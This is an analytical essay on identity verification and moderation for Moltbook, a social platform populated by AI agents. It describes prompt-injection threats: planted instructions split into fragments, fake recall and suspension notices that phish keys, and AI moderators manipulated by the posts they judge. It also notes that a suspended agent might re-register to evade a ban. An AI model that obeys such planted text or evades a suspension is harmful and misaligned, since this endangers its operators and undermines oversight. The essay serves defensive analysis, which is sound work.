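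In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, an agent can then prove that a unique human backs it. The Daily Perspective's *World ID's Agent Kit offers proof of human backing for AI bots* (2026) explains that a website can recognize when several agents belong to one person and apply a shared limit to them. AgentKit also works with a system for tiny payments, but payments alone would not stop a determined attacker. Unchained lists OpenClaw among the supported agents, so much of Moltbook's population could in principle use AgentKit.

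Few operators are likely to have a World ID, however. Almost 18 million people had used an Orb by April 2026, less than 2 percent of World's original goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). If Moltbook's 17,000 owners had enrolled at the same rate as the world's population, about 37 of them could pass the check. The real number is probably higher, since people who run AI agents are more interested in technology than most. A strict requirement would still shut out most operators.

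Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) also reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary users to sign up. The company behind the project began laying off staff in June, but World has kept expanding. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported that a July token sale raised $52 million to bring World ID to more users of Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) described a version for banks in October. The published totals count verified people but don't show how many of them have linked an agent.

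Regulators and courts in several countries have restricted World. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's authority prohibited payments for iris scans because they could interfere with free consent. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there in May 2025. A platform that accepted only World ID could therefore suddenly lose its source of new verified operators in a country.

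Other schemes tie an agent to a person without necessarily counting people. KYA-OS, which the identity company Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, lets a website see who sent an agent and what they authorized, according to the foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes linking each task cryptographically to the operator's biometric data. But someone could enroll twice unless the system compares every new person with everyone already enrolled. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), digital signatures prevent an attacker from impersonating a registered agent, but only the cost of registration limits how many new agents the attacker can create.

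*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes that people repeatedly complete short live tasks to keep their accounts, since nobody can give their attention to thousands of accounts at once. If each account required one minute a week, maintaining 51,710 accounts would take 862 hours a week, or about 22 full-time workers, which a well-funded attacker could afford. The scheme also needs tasks that AI cannot do, and these are increasingly hard to find.

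| Technique | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest operator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee for every account | The fee, which is hardest on the poor | Profitable scams can absorb it |
| Refundable deposit | Interest, and the deposit if caught | Money tied up, and a risk of losing it unfairly | Undetected attackers get everything back |
| Phone or social-account check | The price of a number or account | Some time and privacy | Attackers buy them in bulk |
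| Link analysis | Work to keep accounts looking separate | Nothing, unless flagged by mistake | Attackers adapt, and honest agents look alike |
| Personhood credential | A real person for each credential | Enrollment, and exclusion for those who cannot enroll | People rent out credentials, or an issuer cheats |
| World ID | A person willing to visit an Orb | A trip and an iris scan | Rented identities, low enrollment and regulators' bans |

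### Bans that reach the operator

A ban on Moltbook currently affects little beyond the banned account. With a personhood credential, Moltbook could suspend the pseudonym behind the agent, along with every other agent the same person runs there. The operator could not return with the same credential. Moltbook could also set a combined posting limit for all of an operator's agents, so a spammer could not evade it by spreading a burst of posts over many accounts.

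This gives operators a reason to supervise their agents without making them reveal their names. It would also strengthen a negligence claim against a platform that knew about Sybil attacks and did not use an affordable way to count operators. But the ban would not apply on other sites. A mistaken ban would also be more serious than it is now, since an honest operator could not open a new account, so Moltbook would need a proper appeals process.

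People can also rent out their credentials, which is a harder problem. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI. They think limiting the number of accounts per credential would help, because each person would have less to sell. Frequent renewal would help too, but a person could keep renewing for as long as the attacker pays.

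The threat of a ban from Moltbook will not deter people who have never wanted to use it from lending their credentials. World's payments for iris scans suggest that many people will give up sensitive information for a modest sum, and lending a credential may feel like a smaller sacrifice. If lenders charged $10, the 4,250 identities in the earlier example would cost $42,500. A platform could raise the price by making the credential necessary for services that people value, such as banking, and suspending it everywhere after abuse. But this would require linking a person's activity across services, which the credential is designed to prevent, and would be far too harsh a punishment for a misbehaving agent.

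Renting also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. The lender did not write the agent's instructions and may know nothing about the agent, while the person who wrote them has no recorded connection to the account. A lender who took money from a stranger for access to a platform full of scams was probably careless, at least morally. But treating the lender as the operator would let the real operator escape, and the lender may have been paid very little and be unable to compensate a victim.

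### One person, one harmful agent

Even a perfect system would not prevent most of the harms in the earlier examples. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only one account and one operator. One post is enough to accuse a builder of cheating or to recommend a skill that steals customer records. A verified operator limited to one agent can still do any of these things.

A personhood credential also doesn't give the builder anyone to sue, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, so the builder would still need something like escrow. And if 10,000 agents crash the seed shop's website, each may belong to a different, honest person with a valid credential.

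## Moderation when the readers are machines

A verified operator with one agent can still publish a harmful post, so a platform also has to judge the posts themselves. Moderators on an ordinary forum consider how a post will affect the people who read it. On Moltbook they also have to consider what an agent might do after reading it. The same post can affect people and agents very differently. If a post says that a skill sorted someone's order records in seconds and only needs access to the customer folder, a person sees a dull product tip, but a shop's agent may install the skill. An insult may hurt the person it names but have no effect on an agent.

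Agents also leave moderators very little time. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first 40 days, found that posts that drew comments typically got the first one within 55 seconds. Many of these comments had little to do with the post, so some probably came from scripts that had not read it. Even so, an agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes may reach a post long before a human moderator does.

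Removing a planted instruction, like removing a false accusation from an ordinary forum, keeps new readers from seeing it, but it does not clear what agents have already saved. Platformer quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warn that an attacker can split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately. An agent may store the pieces and combine them later, and a moderator who sees them one at a time may find nothing to remove.

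Moltbook can't rely on its readers to raise the alarm, either. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.16 million upvotes on posts and only 19,340 downvotes.

### The moderator's choices

| Measure | What the platform does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen before display | Checks each post before any agent can read it | Mistakes hold back honest posts |
| Delay | Holds posts for a fixed time | Achieves little unless someone inspects them meanwhile |
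| Show text as data | Marks posts as quotations and disables links and commands | A model may still obey the text |
| Limit posting rates | Caps how much an account can post in an hour or a day | One post may be enough to do harm |
| Remove | Deletes the post | Agents may already have acted on it or stored it |
| Suspend the agent | Blocks the account | The operator may register another |
| Suspend every agent of its operator | Blocks all accounts that belong to one person or firm | The platform has to know which accounts those are |

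Screening posts, delaying them and displaying them as data are the best protections against planted instructions because all three take effect before an agent reads a post. Delay is more useful if Moltbook uses the time to compare posts. It would then notice nearly 5,000 copies of a message offering to trade upvotes posted in one minute, though it might miss a single copy.

Moltbook could show text to agents as data by sending each post in a field marked as a stranger's words and changing any commands so that software could not run them directly. The marking would work only if each agent's own software preserved it. Changing commands would inconvenience agents that share code for good reasons, and the approach would not stop false recommendations, which contain no commands to disable.

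Suspending a few accounts can sometimes remove a large share of harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors produced 20.5 percent of the posts and comments that their software classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious, though these labels include the same broad "manipulative" class that made the 10a Labs figures uncertain. Suspending an operator's other agents is harder. Almost every X account linked to any agent was linked to just one, so a ban based on X accounts would rarely reach a second agent, even if the same person ran dozens.

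A platform could also recall a post, as a manufacturer recalls a product. Moltbook may have a record of which agents retrieved a post before its removal, and could tell them to discard anything they saved from it. But agents do not always record where a memory came from, and attackers could send false recall notices.

### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They also found 41 archived copies of the three files of instructions for agents using Moltbook. They identified six changes between successive copies and compared activity in the week before each change with activity in the week after. For the last change, they had only four days of later data.

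| Date | Change to the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | No more than 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | The share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent, as new posts outpaced comments |
| 8 February | New agents limited on their first day to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community | Average first-day posts and comments fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
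| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3 to 15.6 percent |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, which told agents not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

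Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed behavior overnight, while agents largely ignored soft guidance. For example, Moltbook had long recommended in a reference file that agents upvote good contributions, but 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes. They argue that agents act on a recommendation only when it becomes a step in the checklist they run on each visit.

The general idea is plausible, but the individual results are weaker than they look, because there was no comparison group and Moltbook was changing quickly for other reasons. The cryptocurrency rule is the clearest example. Posts on the forbidden subject fell by 83 percent, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. This implies that posts on all other subjects combined, which the rule did not cover, fell by about 79 percent. Most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts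 therefore probably had another cause.

After the three-post limit on new agents took effect, they still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day. Either Moltbook did not enforce the limit on everyone or the researchers measured the day differently. The number of new agents also nearly tripled between the two periods, so the groups may not have been alike.

The distinction between hard limits and soft guidance is also unclear. The March instruction not to post without a reason was only a written request, yet it preceded one of the largest changes. The same checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, which had no measurable effect in four days. After the checklist added a step on upvoting, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

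### What this implies about Moltbook's responsibility

Even if the true effects are smaller, Moltbook seems to have more influence over its users than an ordinary forum has over its own. A forum for people would be unlikely to halve its number of posts within days by editing a text file. This matters because a party's responsibility for preventing harm depends partly on how easily it could have prevented it.

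Moltbook could use its files to tell agents never to run commands they find in posts, and to ask their operators before installing a skill. An attacker's agent would ignore this, but the agents that need protection are mostly the ones that follow the files. Some would still obey a planted instruction, because a model that ignores its operator's orders may ignore Moltbook's too. But the precaution would take almost no effort, so Moltbook would have little excuse for not trying it.

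The study gives less support to the idea that Moltbook is the author of what agents write. The agents' tone, vocabulary and self-descriptions stayed much the same after every change, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the underlying language models. The case for holding Moltbook responsible is therefore stronger when thousands of agents flood the site or visit the seed shop together than when one agent invents an accusation against a builder.

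### Screening 228,684 posts

Even an accurate filter that screens every post makes many mistakes when malicious posts are rare. In the 10a Labs sample, 3,378 of 228,684 posts, or 1.48 percent, were malicious. A filter that correctly classified 95 percent of the malicious posts and 95 percent of the others would catch about 3,200 malicious posts and wrongly flag about 11,300 others.

| Result | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
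|---|---|---|
| Malicious posts caught | 3,209 | 3,344 |
| Malicious posts missed | 169 | 34 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 11,265 | 2,253 |
| Total flags | 14,474 | 5,597 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 22% | 60% |
| Time to review the flags at one minute each | 241 hours | 93 hours |

At 95 percent accuracy, nearly four in five flags are wrong because non-malicious posts outnumber malicious ones by about 67 to 1. Even a small error rate on the non-malicious posts produces more flags than there are malicious posts. Raising the accuracy to 99 percent cuts the number of wrong flags by four fifths, but two in five flags are still wrong.

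People could check the flags before Moltbook acted on them. The sample covers 17 days, so the less accurate filter would need about 14 hours of review a day, or two people working full shifts. If reviewers had to inspect a skill's code and spent five minutes on each flag, the job would need nine people.

Moderators would also have to check comments, because agents read those as well as posts. Over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, Moltbook received about 200,000 posts and comments a day. If 1.48 percent of these were malicious, a filter that was right 95 percent of the time would flag about 12,700 a day. Reviewing the flagged items at one minute each would take 26 people. Meta could easily afford this, but Moltbook probably couldn't have before the sale. A court judging what precautions were reasonable should take that into account.

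With so many false alarms, a flag justifies holding a post for review but is weak grounds for suspending an agent. Holding posts would also delay some honest warnings about dangerous skills, since the filter is likely to flag them. Some malicious posts would still get through, and any one of the 169 that the weaker filter misses could reach thousands of agents.

### Agents as moderators

AI could do much of the reviewing, and it can also do something that would be impractical with people, which is to question the author of every doubtful post. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built a moderator called Bot-Mod that does this. It examines posts that have already passed an ordinary content filter, and works as follows:

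1. A language model estimates from the post how likely it is that the agent has each of five aims. One is honest participation. The others are hidden promotion, pushing a political or ideological message, extracting information or actions from others, and spam.
2. The moderator asks up to three questions. One is an unexpected question about how the agent works, one asks for details that someone could check, and one makes a confident claim about the agent's aim for the agent to correct.
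3. After each answer, the model calculates how probable that answer would be if the agent had each aim, and updates its estimates.
4. It stops early if it is nearly certain. It flags the agent if the four malicious aims together are at least as likely as honest participation.

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on artificial posts and comments modeled on Moltbook, written by agents running on three small models. Asking questions worked better than judging the text alone, especially for comments, which are shorter and reveal less. In communities like those used to tune it, Bot-Mod caught 67 percent of malicious items and wrongly flagged 9 percent of honest ones.

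However, more than 40 percent of the test items were malicious. If Bot-Mod achieved the same rates on the 10a Labs sample, it would catch about 2,270 malicious posts and wrongly flag about 20,500 others, so only one flag in ten would be correct. This comparison is rough because the two studies define "malicious" differently. The system also needs about 18 model calls per item, or over four million for the whole sample. And because it looks for bad intentions, it may miss an honest agent that an attacker has deceived into recommending a harmful skill.

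An AI moderator can itself be manipulated, because it has to read a planted instruction to judge it and may follow that instruction. Moltbook could limit the damage by giving the moderating model no tools or memory and accepting only a verdict from it, but the verdict could still be wrong. In Al-Lawati and colleagues' tests, a more conventional AI judge, which simply read the agents' answers, tended to accept malicious agents' claims of innocence.

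Adding more AI moderators helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent filters that were each right 95 percent of the time would both miss only about 8 of the 3,378 malicious posts. If they made all the same mistakes, they would both miss the same 169. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges choosing between pairs of answers shared enough errors to make their agreement misleading. Judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as judges from the same company, although Kim and colleagues had found closer agreement within companies. Either way, a second opinion from another company's model adds less than it seems to. Text that deceives the moderating model may also deceive the agents reading it if they run on similar models.

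### Moderation under Meta and on ordinary platforms

The evidence in *Form Without Function* ends on 9 March 2026, the day before Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. Much less is known publicly about moderation since then. The new terms of service assign responsibility to users, but as of early December 2026 it was hard to find public figures on how many posts Moltbook removes, how often it makes mistakes or what happens to appeals.

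*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), whose data run to 29 March, describes Moltbook as a site that "does not enforce or verify agent authenticity". This suggests that Meta had not stopped people from posing as agents in its first weeks of owning the site. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains daily records for 78 days from before and after the purchase, which researchers could use to test whether spam or cryptocurrency promotion declined.

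Ordinary platforms, by contrast, have spent decades trying to keep bots out, so an agent that uses an account with its owner's permission can look like an intruder. This may have happened to Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina. According to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), which summarizes a 404 Media report, Thomas gave Meta's own agent, Muse, access to the company's Facebook pages. Meta then disabled the accounts because it suspected that the agent was a hacker. Thomas sued in November 2026, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work and seeking $75,000.

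These are one side's allegations, and one case cannot show how Facebook or its competitors treat agents in general. But the case shows how much an operator can lose when a platform misjudges an agent, especially if the operator cannot get a person to review the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that AI often handled the appeals too.

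### Who receives the notice and the appeal

If Moltbook suspends an agent and notifies only the agent, the operator may never find out. The agent may not pass the message on, or an attacker may control it. The agent might even register a new account to continue its task. Agents that routinely act on suspension notices would also be easy to trick with fake notices asking them to confirm their keys.

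The notice should therefore go to the operator, who can correct the agent's instructions or clear its memory. Moltbook can reach many operators by email or through the X account that claimed the agent, but neither is reliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71 percent of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no description, which suggests that many owners rarely use them. Email may fail in the shop's case, because the suspended agent answers the shop's email.

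To be useful, the notice should identify the post, the rule it broke, and whether software made the decision. It should also explain what the operator has to change, since an unchanged agent will probably do the same thing again. The person who complained about the post should hear the outcome too.

Whether Moltbook should hear from the operator before acting depends on the danger. If an agent is spreading instructions to steal customer files, Moltbook should suspend it immediately and consider an appeal afterwards, because other agents may act within minutes. If the dispute is about whether a builder cheated someone, Moltbook could hide the post and leave the agent active while it hears both sides. An operator whose agent has been hijacked needs help more than punishment, and a new access key may be enough if the attacker only stole the old one.

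Operators will often let their agents write the appeals. Thomas says Muse drove his legal response to Meta. This is acceptable in principle, but agents could produce thousands of appeals with almost no effort, so Moltbook would be justified in allowing only one appeal per suspension and requiring the operator to confirm it.

A person should decide the appeal, because running the AI moderator again may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the post. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave several models about 71,000 pairs of posts and critical comments from Reddit and Moltbook, and measured how often each model declined to respond. Switching from one version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to the next changed that rate by 28 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between communities, and switching between two Claude versions made almost no difference on Moltbook.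 The study did not measure decisions to remove posts, but its results are still a good reason for Moltbook to keep the original post, the model version, the moderator's instructions and the verdict, so that the person hearing the appeal can see what the decision was based on.
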